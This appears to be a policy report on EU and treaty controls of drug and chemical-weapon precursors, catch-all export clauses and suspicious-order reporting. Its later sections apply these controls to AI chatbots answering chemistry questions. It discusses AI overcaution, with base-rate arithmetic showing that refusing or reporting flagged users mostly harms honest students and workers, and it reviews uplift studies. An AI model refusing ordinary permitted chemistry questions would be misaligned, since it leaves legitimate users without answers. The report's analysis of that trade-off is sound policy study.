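A simple model shows how much faster listing can achieve. Suppose that authorities need L months to list a new chemical after traffickers start using it, and that traffickers then need R months to bring a replacement into use. Over many cycles, the share of time in which traffickers have an unlisted chemical is

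share = L ÷ (L + R)

If L is 14 months and R is 6 months (an invented figure), traffickers have an unlisted chemical 70% of the time. Cutting L to 10 months, the Commission's target, lowers the share only to about 63%. If L stays at 14 months but replacements become so difficult that R rises to 24, the share falls to about 37%. If traffickers have a replacement ready on the day of the listing, as they did in 2020, R is zero and the share is 100% however fast the authorities work.

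The Commission's own estimates support this. It expects an urgent procedure to save up to three months per listing but to reduce the illicit trade in precursors by only about 3%. It expects a broad listing, which covers many chemicals at once, to reduce that trade by around 60% for at least two years.

The 60% figure should be treated with caution. It comes mainly from the 2020 listings, after which seizures of amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors fell from about 10 tonnes a quarter to 2 tonnes by 2022. The Commission compared this decline with its estimate of what would have happened without the listings. It calls the decline sustained, but seizures of designer precursors more than tripled in 2023. The effect may have lasted two years, but the data give little reason to expect it to last much longer.

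### Listing families of chemicals

Authorities use family scheduling to try to make replacements harder to find. They list a defined group of related chemicals in one entry instead of adding each chemical after it appears. The weapons schedules already include some such groups, but the drug treaty has traditionally listed chemicals one by one.

In 2020 the INCB suggested that governments list closely related chemicals together, work faster, and create a separate category for chemicals with no known lawful use. Authorities would then be able to seize shipments of chemicals in that category without having to monitor a lawful trade that barely exists. In March 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted Resolution 65/3, which encourages governments that control a chemical to consider controlling related ones that could easily take its place.

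The UN listing of March 2024 was the first direct application of that resolution. Sixteen of the 18 chemicals were designer precursors in two closely related series. Authorities had never seized most of the relatives that the listing added. These chemicals did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of illicit use, but every member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted for the listing, according to the European Commission. The EU had already listed the same relatives in January.

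The UN still named each of the 16 chemicals. National laws go further, and the European Commission's annexes describe considerable differences among them:

- The United States lists certain core chemicals together with specified families of their derivatives, meaning chemicals made by modifying the original.
- Canada covers derivatives and analogues (chemicals of similar structure) in general, and names some of them as examples.
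- China listed all members of one type of derivative of two precursors in September 2024, where the UN had named only some of them.
- Mexico controls the derivatives of one precursor but worked with its chemical industry to name each of them, in order to avoid loopholes.

Canada's approach is closest to a standard, because someone has to decide whether two chemicals are similar enough, and it is also the hardest for traffickers to design around. Mexico's is the clearest for companies but covers only what its drafters thought of.

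There is some evidence that broad listing slows the appearance of new substances, though it comes from finished drugs rather than precursors. The United States placed all fentanyl-related substances under control in February 2018, and China followed in April 2019. The US Justice Department testified that the US measure had significantly slowed the arrival of new fentanyl-related substances. But the department had an interest in defending its policy, and the fentanyl market changed in other ways over those years.

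### Drawing the boundary of a family

The European Commission considered two ways to define a family of chemicals. The first names a type of derivative and sets limits, such as a maximum size. The second gives a general chemical formula and its permitted variations, so that any chemical either fits or does not. No government had yet used a general formula for drug precursors, although two EU members had used one for new recreational drugs.

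The annexes test two ways of defining a family of chemicals on a list of about 110 possible designer precursors. Naming types of derivative would miss 18 of the 110 and would probably also include chemicals with legitimate uses. A general formula would cover 173 chemicals, 73 of which were not on the list, and would miss six whose structures were too different. Any definition of a family therefore covers too much and too little at the same time, a weakness Kaplow attributes to rules generally.

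The Commission then compared two versions of a new category for designer precursors. It also considered a lighter reform without family listing, but expected this to do little about the problem.

| | Narrower version | Wider version |
|---|---|---|
| Designer precursors covered | About 100–200 | About 300–400 |
| Small quantities for research | Notify the authorities | Obtain a special license |
| One-time cost to companies of checking their products | €7.7 million | €20.5 million |
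| Added cost to authorities of enforcing the ban | About 10% | About 50% |
| Commission's rating for preventing illicit trade (−3 to +3) | +3 | +3 |
| Commission's rating for research and innovation (−3 to +3) | 0 | −1 |

The wider version should make replacements harder to find, but the Commission could not predict how much more it would reduce trafficking. It gave both versions the highest mark for preventing illicit trade and preferred the narrower one, which was cheaper. Of the 27 national authorities that answered a survey question, only 6 favored extending advance listing as far as possible, and 13 wanted a limited extension or none. Some authorities warned that they could not enforce a ban on chemicals they could not clearly identify.

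The estimate of companies' costs is probably too low. For the narrower version, the Commission multiplied 1.5 hours per chemical by 1,200 companies, 120 additional chemicals and a wage of €35.65 an hour:

1.5 × 1,200 × 120 × €35.65 ≈ €7.7 million

But a company needs 1.5 hours when it has a chemical's registry number, and many designer precursors have none. Companies reported needing 7 to 12 hours for chemicals without one, which would put the cost at about €36 million to €62 million. The Commission replies that checking a group of closely related chemicals takes less time per chemical than checking unrelated ones, which is plausible. Software can also compare chemical structures automatically, and the companies that used it reported one-time costs of at most €4,000. The actual cost therefore depends largely on how many small companies get access to such software.

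### The cost to research

Designer precursors have almost no lawful market, so a broad ban would seem to do little harm to lawful users. Companies and laboratories in the EU declared lawful use of about 70 kilograms a year between 2018 and 2022, a tiny fraction of all lawful use of Category 1 chemicals. Imports and exports came to about 52 transactions a year, and only 105 companies or institutions held a license for these chemicals.

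Access matters more to researchers than quantity. A distributor that supplies pharmaceutical laboratories with compounds for drug screening told the Commission's consultants that its sales seldom exceed 5 to 10 milligrams. A license designed for tonnes of material is a heavy burden on a sale that small. Six of the 15 companies that reported side effects from the growing illicit trade in designer precursors said it had made research on new chemicals harder or more expensive.

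The figures for lawful use may also understate demand, because chemists can avoid the paperwork by choosing a different project. And a chemical with no known use today may acquire one. The European Commission accepts that it cannot rule out future lawful uses, and has concluded that a ban with no exemptions would harm research.

Its preferred version therefore combines a list with a limited purpose test. It would ban the whole family by default, but researchers with a legitimate use could notify the authorities, or apply for a license for larger quantities. This is close to Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the EU's default would cover only chemicals that hardly anyone uses lawfully, rather than every toxic chemical, so few honest people would have to explain themselves.

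An AI developer could use a similar distinction. Refusing to help people obtain any member of a family of designer precursors would inconvenience a small number of chemists, but refusing for a family that includes common solvents or medicines would affect many people. A model may also be able to reason about a chemical's structure and recognize a relative that is not on any list. But if a family is defined too broadly, the model would refuse ordinary questions from the pharmaceutical researchers whom the Commission wanted to protect, and they would have no office to notify.

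### Progress of the EU proposal

The Commission completed its assessment on December 3, 2025 and sent it to the member states' governments with the proposed regulation. In 2026 the EU also notified its trading partners of the proposal through the World Trade Organization. Both the assessment and a notice on the Bangladesh Trade Portal state that trade in designer precursors, the new category, would require prior notification or a license, depending on the quantity or purpose.

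The Commission allowed at least 18 months for Parliament and the governments to negotiate, and assumed the new rules would enter into force in the middle or second half of 2027. On that timetable, the proposal would still be under negotiation in late 2026. Until then, the Commission's baseline remains the existing rules, under which it expected to keep adding designer precursors to Category 1, about 30 by 2029.

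The proposal would also require member states to act on suspicious external trade in unlisted chemicals, which a catch-all clause now only allows them to do. The Commission evidently does not expect even a family list to include every chemical that traffickers will use.

### Effects on the supply of drugs

Governments control precursors to reduce the supply of drugs, but the evidence that this works is much weaker than the evidence that traffickers stop using listed chemicals. The literature review in the European Commission's annexes found limited evidence that precursor controls significantly change the price or purity of drugs, with a few exceptions such as early American regulations. Shortages occur but tend to be brief. In studies of public health, some controls preceded a fall in the number of people who needed treatment, while others had no significant effect or the opposite effect.

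Researchers have trouble measuring these effects because nobody knows how much of a drug criminals produce. Price is an uncertain indicator because many users keep buying when it rises, and they may also switch to another drug. Producers can respond to a shortage by diluting what they sell.

The quantities involved may help explain why seizures alone have not ended the supply in the EU. The European Commission estimates that producers needed 181 to 362 tonnes of key precursors to make the amphetamines consumed in the EU in 2022, and that authorities seized about 29 tonnes, or 8% to 16% of that. For ecstasy, authorities seized 18.8 tonnes of precursors, more than the 16.5 tonnes needed for EU consumption, but the drug remained available, probably because much of the production is for export. A Dutch study estimated that producers in the Netherlands alone made 147.7 tonnes of ecstasy in 2017,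 about nine times what the whole EU consumed that year. These are rough estimates of a hidden trade, but even a large error would leave production far above local demand.

Designer precursors also require extra processing, which creates more chemical waste, and criminals often dump it. The Commission warns that a wider ban could push producers toward chemicals that are worse for the environment and for the people who take the drugs.

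Meanwhile, honest companies keep paying to comply with the controls. The Commission, citing Blemings and Cunningham's *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor controls* (2025), says such measures affect illegal trade for a limited time but legal trade permanently. An AI system that refused questions about a list of chemicals could have a similar effect. It would turn away students and manufacturers every day, while a determined poisoner might be delayed only until he thought to ask about an unlisted chemical.

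A temporary reduction in drug supply can still be worthwhile. The Commission also cites Cunningham and Finlay (2013), who studied American controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in the 1990s. The controls made methamphetamine less available for a time, and fewer children entered foster care as a result. The Commission argues that the children who stayed out of care benefited long after the drug market had recovered.

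## Catch-all clauses and reports of suspicious orders

A catch-all clause allows or requires authorities to act on an unlisted item when its intended use is suspect. Governments add these clauses to their control lists because no list covers everything a buyer might misuse. The clauses work only if somebody, usually a company rather than an official, notices that an order is suspect. Governments have used them in weapons-related export controls for decades. The EU has a similar clause for drug precursors, but few of its members have put it into effect for unlisted chemicals.

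### How a catch-all differs from the purpose criterion

Like the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a catch-all clause depends on intended use and covers chemicals that appear on no list. But the criterion defines a prohibited weapon, so someone who holds a toxic chemical in order to poison people commits an offense under any national law that copies it. A catch-all clause usually only requires an exporter to report a sale or apply for a license. If the sale turns out to be lawful, officials approve it and the goods leave late.

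A court needs strong evidence of purpose before it convicts anyone, but an official needs much less to demand a license application, because a mistake only delays an honest company and gives it extra paperwork.

Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials, explain in their chapter *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty's detailed trade rules concern scheduled chemicals. Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a country outside the treaty, for example, the recipient government must certify what it is for and who will use it. The treaty requires no such certificate for an unscheduled chemical, so a government that wants to check the shipment in advance needs its own rule, such as a catch-all clause.

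### Knowing, being told and suspecting

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) governs exports of dual-use goods, software and technology from the European Union. An exporter always needs authorization for an item on the regulation's main list. Article 4 extends the requirement to unlisted items that a buyer may want for purposes such as developing, producing, storing or spreading chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for some military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

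The exporter's duty depends on what it knows. The text published by the Council of the European Union sets out three standards:

| Standard | What the exporter knows | What the exporter must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | The authorities have said that the item is or may be for such a use | Obtain authorization | Every member state |
| Aware | The item is for such a use | Notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorization | Every member state |
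| Grounds for suspecting | There is reason to suspect that the item is or may be for such a use | Obtain authorization | Member states that choose to adopt the rule |

*"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), by a US Commerce Department official, gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. If a European government had told the seller that the computer might be for a weapons program, the seller would need authorization. If the seller learned this from the bakery, it would have to notify the authorities. If the seller merely found the order strange and had reason to suspect a weapons program, its duty would depend on the country it was exporting from.

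Being informed by the authorities is the easiest standard for a company to follow, and it lets a government act on intelligence that no company has. But it does not cover buyers the government has not noticed. The awareness standard can cover them, but only if the exporter knows the intended use, so a company that avoids asking questions may never have to report anything. The suspicion standard gives companies less reason to avoid asking. The regulation's preamble also calls on exporters to screen their transactions for risk, taking their own size into account.

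Many EU governments have not adopted the suspicion standard. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 15 of the 27 member states and two of Belgium's regions had done so by May 2026. The other 11 member states, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, had not. A company in Finland that is suspicious of an order therefore needs authorization to ship it, while a company in Germany with the same suspicion could ship without authorization unless the German authorities intervened.

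The number of states with the suspicion standard has apparently doubled in four years. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) listed only seven, again including Belgium in part. Some of the rise probably reflects better record-keeping, since the 2022 table recorded no such rule in Italy, but the 2026 notice cites an Italian law in force since February 2018. The Netherlands was listed as having the standard in 2022 but not in 2026.

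American rules combine awareness and suspicion in one standard. According to Nilsson, an exporter "knows" about a weapons use if it has reason to believe there is one, and must then apply for a license. He concedes that this standard makes the controls challenging for exporters. When the rules first took effect, companies told the government that they did not know which buyers and uses it was worried about, so the government set up a process to tell them, by letter or by publishing the names of buyers of concern. It also issued guidance on "red flags," signs that a buyer may not be legitimate, such as the bakery's computer.

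### Iraq's purchases and the Australia Group

Modern export controls on chemical weapons materials largely grew out of the Iran-Iraq War. In early 1984, United Nations investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had obtained at least some of the precursors and materials for them through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several countries responded by restricting exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed, and it soon became clear that buyers were trying to get around them.

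Australia proposed that these countries coordinate. Fifteen of them and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, and the arrangement became known as the Australia Group. This informal group now includes 42 countries and the EU. Its members agree on common lists and guidelines by consensus, then apply them through their own laws. According to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025), members strengthened their controls considerably in the late 1980s, after it emerged that a network of western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant.

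The United States had introduced a catch-all for nuclear uses in the early 1980s. Nilsson says that before and during the Gulf War of 1991, American officials discovered that Iraq had also used low-level dual-use goods to make chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Washington could have listed many more goods, but it was shortening its lists as the Cold War ended. It processed 175,000 individual export licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By 2000, more than 95% of American exports were goods not on the control list. A broader catch-all let the government keep its lists short and still intervene when a particular buyer looked dangerous.

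The Australia Group adopted a catch-all clause in June 2002, 17 years after its first meeting. In *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the group stated that it was the first export control regime to include one in its public guidelines. *Australia Group Concludes New Chem-Bio Control Measures* (Brugger 2002) reports that the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed gave members a reason to finish the work. Most members already had such a clause in national law, so the main effect was to oblige newer members to adopt one and to give all members a common minimum.

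That minimum is fairly low. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) cover exporters who have been informed by their government or who are aware of a weapons use, but not those who only have grounds to suspect one. The guidelines also contain a "no undercut" policy for listed goods. If one member refuses to license a sale, another member must consult it before approving essentially the same sale to the same buyer. This policy does not apply to refusals under a catch-all clause, so a buyer turned down in one country may get the same unlisted item from another. The group encourages members to share information about these refusals, but this would help only if the second government received it in time. The gap is smaller within the EU, because under Article 4 the members' procedure for examining one another's refusals also covers unlisted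 items.

Catch-all clauses are also useful while a technology is too new to list. A list entry needs stable technical limits, such as a minimum size or performance. Brockmann reports that while these limits are still changing, many states prefer to rely on contact with researchers and companies, and use a catch-all if a particular export worries them. Those states may be unwilling to burden a promising field before they agree on the danger.

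It is hard to tell how many dangerous exports these clauses have stopped. Brockmann reports that members exchange their refusals in strict confidence, so outsiders cannot count them. Nilsson's account is favorable, but he is an official describing his own department's policy. He does admit that the controls have at times burdened both government and industry.

Germany's main industry federation, BDI, objects for a different reason. Its *EU Dual-Use Reform* argues that catch-all rules do not catch everything, because they depend on companies to police themselves. It accepts that engineers can judge whether an order poses a risk of weapons proliferation, since they know what the product can do. The federation has an interest in lighter rules, but its point about expertise is sound. A clerk who knows only a chemical's name and price is unlikely to notice that an order makes no technical sense.

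### Drug equipment and unlisted precursors

Article 13 of the 1988 drug convention is a similar provision for equipment, but it has no tables like those for precursors. According to the INCB, it calls on governments to take the measures they deem appropriate to stop materials and equipment from being traded or diverted for illicit drug production, and to cooperate in doing so. Ordinary laboratory equipment therefore falls under Article 13 because of what someone plans to do with it. Governments decide for themselves how to determine the intended use, and the article sets no common standard of knowledge like those in the EU's export rules.

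For unlisted chemicals, the INCB keeps a surveillance list. Some entries are broad enough to cover common derivatives. The list comes with recommended actions for authorities and companies, but they have no legal duty to follow them.

EU law goes further: member states must give their authorities powers over suspicious dealings in listed precursors, and may extend those powers to unlisted ones. Officials can demand information about orders and enter business premises. They can also detain and seize consignments inside the EU, and stop shipments in trade with countries outside it.

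The European Commission concluded that the clause had not been successful for unlisted chemicals, and gave three reasons. Adoption was optional, and only a few member states passed the necessary rules. Authorities in those states struggled to find enough evidence to justify intervening, because the chemicals were not formally controlled. And the external trade rules let officials forbid an import or export but not seize the goods, which did little to deter traffickers.

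These weaknesses reinforce each other. A port officer who finds a drum of an unlisted chemical cannot treat it as proof of wrongdoing, because it may well be legal to own. He needs evidence about the buyer, but may have only a falsified customs declaration. Even if he blocks the shipment, the owner keeps the drum and can try again at another border.

There is some evidence that traffickers bring precursors into the EU through the least guarded entry points. The Commission says that 40% of the key precursors seized in 2023 were found at EU borders other than those of their destination country, and it treats this as a sign of that practice. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawful goods also often enter the EU through one country on their way to another. But Europol and other investigators independently told the Commission that criminals exploit weak entry points.

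The Commission's second reason is the hardest to fix by changing the law. A government can make adoption compulsory and add a power of seizure, but it cannot create evidence of a buyer's purpose by passing a law. The companies that receive the orders hold most of what officials could learn about that purpose.

### Reports from companies

EU law requires companies that trade in listed precursors to notify the authorities of suspicious transactions. In 2023, authorities in 16 member states received 324 notifications. Three of those states received about two-thirds of them, and seven states reported none.

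The Commission compares these notifications with some 1,900 seizures that year of traditional precursors (those with substantial lawful uses) that had been diverted from legal trade. That is about one notification for every six seizures. The comparison suggests that companies missed or did not report many suspect orders, but the two figures are not directly comparable. One notification may concern several shipments, and a thief may take a chemical without ordering it. If a notification leads the authorities to stop a sale, there may be nothing left to seize, so successful reports can reduce the number of seizures. Some sellers may also turn away suspicious customers without reporting them, which protects the seller but leaves the customer free to try elsewhere.

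The uneven spread among states is better evidence of a problem. Chemical industries differ in size, but it is unlikely that seven states had no suspicious orders in a whole year. Companies there probably did not recognize such orders or did not report them.

The Commission's explanation is that many companies are unaware of the rules or do not know how criminals commonly make drugs. National authorities have guidelines for recognizing suspicious transactions and a voluntary list of unlisted chemicals to watch, but they give these only to companies they trust. Companies that deal in unlisted chemicals may therefore never see either document. The burden of reporting does not seem to be the reason, since companies in the Commission's public consultation complained about customer declarations and trade permits but did not consider the duty to notify particularly burdensome.

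The authorities have reason to keep the warning signs secret, because publishing them would also tell traffickers what to avoid. But secrecy also hides the signs from some of the people best placed to notice them. American officials instead published their red flags for all exporters. Companies are unlikely to report signs that nobody has described to them, but the available figures do not show which approach catches more criminals.

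Companies and national authorities also see their cooperation differently. Of 80 companies the Commission surveyed, 33 rated it positively and 22 negatively. Among 28 national authorities, 8 rated it positively and 12 negatively. This may be because companies think responding to officials is enough, while officials would like companies to contact them first.

### What judgment needs in order to work

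Experience with weapons exports and drug precursors suggests that controls that rely on judgment depend on four conditions. Somebody must have a duty to act, the people who see the orders must know the warning signs, somebody must be able to pause the transaction, and an office must be available to take reports and find out more.

The duty matters because suspicious orders are usually profitable. When the EU let its members decide whether to cover unlisted precursors, most did nothing. An AI developer that only permits its model to be cautious about unlisted chemicals could get similarly inconsistent results, with one version declining a request that the next one answers. It would be easier to train and test a model on a written instruction to look more closely whenever certain signs appear.

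Good warning signs are mismatches between an order and the person placing it. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, officials should consider whether the stated use is appropriate, whether any middlemen are credible, whether anyone has previously refused the buyer, and whether the buyer can handle the item safely. None of these checks depends on the chemical being on a list. A chatbot can judge whether a request fits its stated purpose, but it normally cannot check a buyer's history or premises.

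Even good warning signs mostly flag honest people, because criminals are rare. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a year, 10 of them from criminals. If its warning signs catch 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, it will have about 109 orders to check, and about one in 12 will be from a criminal. Suppose a chatbot with equally accurate warning signs receives a million chemistry questions, 10 of them from would-be poisoners. It will flag 9 of those 10 and about 10,000 honest questions, so only about one flag in 1,100 will be correct.

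The response to a flag therefore has to be mild. A supplier can telephone 109 customers, but a developer that refused or reported all 10,000 honest users would harm them far more than a license application harms an exporter. The developer would do better to treat suspicion as a reason to examine a request more closely, and to refuse outright only when the harmful purpose is clear or the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it.

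Under a catch-all clause, the goods stay in the warehouse while officials look for the evidence they lack at first, and an honest buyer eventually receives them. A chatbot can do something similar by withholding the operational part of an answer while it asks what the user is trying to do. It can still give the safety information at once, so a worker with a leaking drum does not have to wait. But asking the user is a much weaker check than an official investigation, since a poisoner can lie.

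Reporting works best when the recipient knows more than the sender. According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department usually sends a license application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and often involves the intelligence agencies. A company sees one strange order, while these agencies may know that the same buyer has approached five other companies. A model that sees only one conversation has the same limited view as the company. A developer that monitors use across many conversations can see more, but it still lacks a government's intelligence about who the users are.

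### Changes in the EU proposal

The regulation the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would address some of these weaknesses. It would require action against suspicious external trade in unlisted precursors, which should make it harder for traffickers to find a country with no rules at all. Enforcement would still be uneven, because 11 of the 37 national authorities the Commission surveyed said they lacked the capacity to enforce even the present rules.

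The proposal would also replace the two existing regulations with a single one. Of 28 authorities, 16 told the Commission that having two was inconvenient. Because of the split, officials can seize a suspicious consignment inside the EU but can only stop it at the external border. A single law would make it easier to align these powers, and a duty to act at the border will deter few traffickers unless officers can also seize the consignments they stop.

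The proposed ban on whole families of designer precursors would largely remove the need for evidence of purpose, because an officer would only have to show that a chemical belongs to a banned family and that the holder has no exemption.

The evidence problem would remain for unlisted chemicals that do have a lawful market. Officials would have a duty to act on suspicious shipments of them, but would still have to explain why a shipment was suspicious. They would still depend on companies for that information, and a small distributor would not learn which orders to report just because governments had a new duty.

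## How controlling knowledge differs from controlling chemicals

All the controls described so far apply to goods that somebody has to make, store and ship. An AI developer who borrows from them relies on an analogy between chemicals and answers, which has four premises:

1. AI answers, like precursors, are inputs to harm.
2. Like precursors, they have legitimate users.
3. A gatekeeper can withhold them.
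4. Withholding them reduces harm.

If all four were true, developers would have much the same reason for refusing some questions as governments have for licensing some chemicals. It is easy to show that people have legitimate uses for the answers, but much harder to show that withholding those answers reduces harm.

### Answers as inputs to harm

A criminal cannot make a drug or a poison without starting materials, and he has to get them from somebody, which is why precursor controls work when they do. He also needs information, but he may already have it or find it in a library. An AI's answer cannot supply the materials, equipment and practical skill he also needs.

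*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, describes preliminary research on biological risks. That research found that the relevant information is widely accessible without AI, and that a lack of expertise or laboratory access holds people back more. The review says most non-state groups are also far from able to make chemical warfare agents, but it warns against complacency. Expertise is partly knowledge, so a model that teaches well might weaken one of the main barriers.

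Many specialists believe that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this belief. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon.

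The Norwegian case is evidence that a determined amateur can acquire the skill without a chatbot, because it happened before chatbots like these existed. But amateurs who tried and failed are much less likely to become case studies.

### Legitimate users

Answers to chemistry questions have legitimate uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to exchange scientific and technical information for permitted purposes. The OPCW calls upholding the ban on chemical weapons while promoting this exchange "a very delicate balancing-act."

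People with legitimate questions about chemicals are also more varied than legitimate buyers of precursors. Most precursor buyers are companies with premises, records and a responsible officer. People who ask a chatbot about a chemical include schoolchildren, worried parents and warehouse workers, and few of them have a license.

A wrong answer can also hurt honest users. A buyer can have a chemical tested for purity, but a layperson may not notice when a model has made something up. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns of invented reactions and false safety protocols. Refusing fewer questions is therefore not enough to protect honest users.

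### What a gatekeeper can see

Governments know a great deal about transfers of the most tightly controlled chemicals. According to Rautenbach and Kumar, the exporting and importing governments must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. Each then declares the chemical's name, structure, quantity, recipient and purpose once a year. The receiving state may not pass the chemical on to a third state. For Schedules 2 and 3, the OPCW compares the quantities that exporters and importers report, and writes to both governments when the figures don't match. These mismatches are a long-standing problem. Some have ordinary causes, such as clerical errors or shipments that leave in December and arrive in January.

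Even this imperfect accounting is impossible for information. An answer has no weight, and someone who passes it on still has it, so an inspector has no missing quantity to find.

Chemicals also run out, so a criminal must find more, and each new order gives a supplier or customs officer another chance to notice him, whereas he needs to get an answer to a chemistry question only once. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which advises research organizations on export controls, makes the same point about technical knowledge. Someone who obtains a controlled item may be able to copy parts of it, but someone who learns how to produce it can make as many as they want. The guidance adds that exported technology is "almost impossible to recover."

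A chatbot receives only text, though sometimes more of it than a chemical supplier, who may get a one-line order. A user may spend half an hour explaining a school project, and the follow-up questions may or may not fit it. But the model usually has no address to check the user's account against.

An AI developer can withhold an answer from its own users, but the same facts may already be available in books, on websites, and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that publishes such a model cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

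### Whether withholding reduces harm

The existence of open-weight models is a serious objection to refusals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, calls the model's marginal contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline." An uplift trial and an outside evaluation found no gain over a comparable open model. If that is right, refusing would prevent little harm, because the person could get similar help from an open model.

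This reasoning has a weakness when every developer uses it. Suppose each new open model makes a novice 2% more capable than the previous model did. No single release would look important, but after 35 releases the novice would be twice as capable. Comparing a model with other models measures only what one developer adds, so to measure the total effect of AI, researchers have to compare people who have AI with people who do not.

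The effect of a refusal also depends on whether the person looks elsewhere. Drug traffickers do, as the EU's seizure records show, but they run businesses and can pay chemists. Someone acting alone and on impulse may give up sooner. A refusal could therefore stop some people even when the information is available elsewhere, although the evidence from precursors gives little idea how many.

The evidence for chemistry in particular is thin. The *Beam Model Technical Report* assesses chemistry knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical threats. The test leaves out anything its writers considered too sensitive to publish. The report acknowledges that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to develop weapons. A high score is also poor evidence about refusals, because the test does not measure what a person could do with the model's help.

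### Uplift from public facts

An answer made up entirely of public facts may still add to someone's ability to cause harm. A hazard warning copied from a label adds almost nothing, but a model may add more when it gathers facts from a hundred documents, leaves out the irrelevant ones, explains the jargon and corrects the reader's mistakes.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that this kind of help matters. Novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to language models and others had only the internet. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the sets using only the internet, and the novices with language models outperformed them on three.

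The comparison group could search the web, so the result suggests that the models add something to public information. The gain could have been larger, since the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. But the ratio alone does not show how accurate the novices became, because an improvement from 5% to 21% correct and one from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold.

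The main evidence on the other side comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which 153 novices did practical work with help from either AI or the internet alone. The AI group was not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks. It finished one task, growing cells, about 15% sooner on average, counting time up to a cutoff, but was not significantly faster or slower at pipetting or molecular cloning. The faster cell work may be real, but with four independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 19% of the time.

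The two studies are compatible, because a model can help a novice answer hard written questions without giving him the manual skill or clean workspace that laboratory work requires. But models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the laboratory result is a weak guide to what current models can do. Both studies also concern biology, and chemical work may involve different obstacles.

Gathering and explaining public facts can probably provide uplift, at least for the parts of a task that someone can do at a desk. A developer therefore cannot justify an answer just by showing that each sentence in it appears somewhere online. That justification is much stronger for a single fact that anyone could find in a minute, because the model saves the user almost no work.

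### The price of a refusal

Chemical controls are expensive, which gives officials a reason to limit them. Governments have to pay inspectors, and companies complain to ministries about forms and fees.

A developer loses almost nothing by refusing a question, but the user goes without an answer and may never learn that the refusal was a mistake. Users affected by the same mistake seldom know about one another, so they are unlikely to organize as an industry federation would. Competition restrains developers somewhat, since annoyed users can switch to another chatbot, but a student who gives up on one question may not bother.

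A refusal rule also applies to everyone at once. If a clerk wrongly turns away an order, the buyer can call another supplier. But a hypothetical model that handles two million chemistry questions a day and wrongly refuses one in 200 would refuse 10,000 legitimate questions daily. An answer that the model should have withheld is likewise available to everyone who asks for it. The developer can correct either mistake for all its users with one update, whereas a government would have to retrain many clerks.

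### The treaty ban on assistance

Governments already restrict some transfers of knowledge. In Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state promises never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*). The words "in any way" seem broad enough to include advice.

The OPCW has published suggested wording for the national laws that apply this ban to people and companies. The wording begins "No person shall" and repeats the ban on assistance almost word for word. A law of this kind could in principle apply to an AI company.

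It is harder to say when an answer amounts to assistance. The nuclear weapons ban treaty uses the same three verbs, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observes in a briefing note on that treaty that international law does not clearly define them. The ICRC suggests looking at what states said during negotiations, similar wording in other weapons treaties, and the general law on when a state is responsible for helping another.

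Whether someone who shares chemical knowledge is assisting in its misuse depends on what they know about the recipient as well as what the information contains. A chemist who coaches someone he knows to be planning a poisoning is clearly assisting, while someone who writes a chemistry textbook is not, even if a poisoner learns more from the book than he would from the chemist. An AI developer is somewhere between the two, because it can be fairly sure that a few of its millions of users have bad intentions but usually doesn't know which ones.

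### Export controls on technology

The EU's export rules define technology much more precisely, as specific information necessary for developing, producing or using goods, whether provided in documents or through assistance such as training and advice. An email or a telephone call to someone outside the EU can count as an export.

For most goods, the rules cover only information that is "peculiarly responsible" for giving a listed item the properties that put it on the list. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of an electronic chip that is listed only if it meets two performance thresholds. A document that explains how to reach only one of them is not controlled.

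The guidance also lists kinds of documents that are generally not specific enough to count as technology, including safety data sheets, catalogs, trade journal articles and general descriptions of industrial processes. A chatbot's answer about a chemical's hazards would usually resemble a safety data sheet, so a developer whose chatbot refused to answer would be stricter than the export rules.

Even when information is specific enough, the rules make three exemptions:

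- **Public domain.** Anyone may export information that is already available without restrictions on passing it on. A fee or registration does not matter if everyone can pay or register, but information is not public if its owner decides case by case who may see it.
- **Basic scientific research.** This covers work that seeks fundamental knowledge and has no specific practical aim as its main purpose. The guidance suggests using a nine-step scale of technological readiness, on which steps 1 and 2 generally qualify, steps 3 and 4 need individual assessment, and anything higher does not qualify.
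- **Patents.** An applicant may include the minimum information that a patent office requires. This exemption does not extend to nuclear technology.

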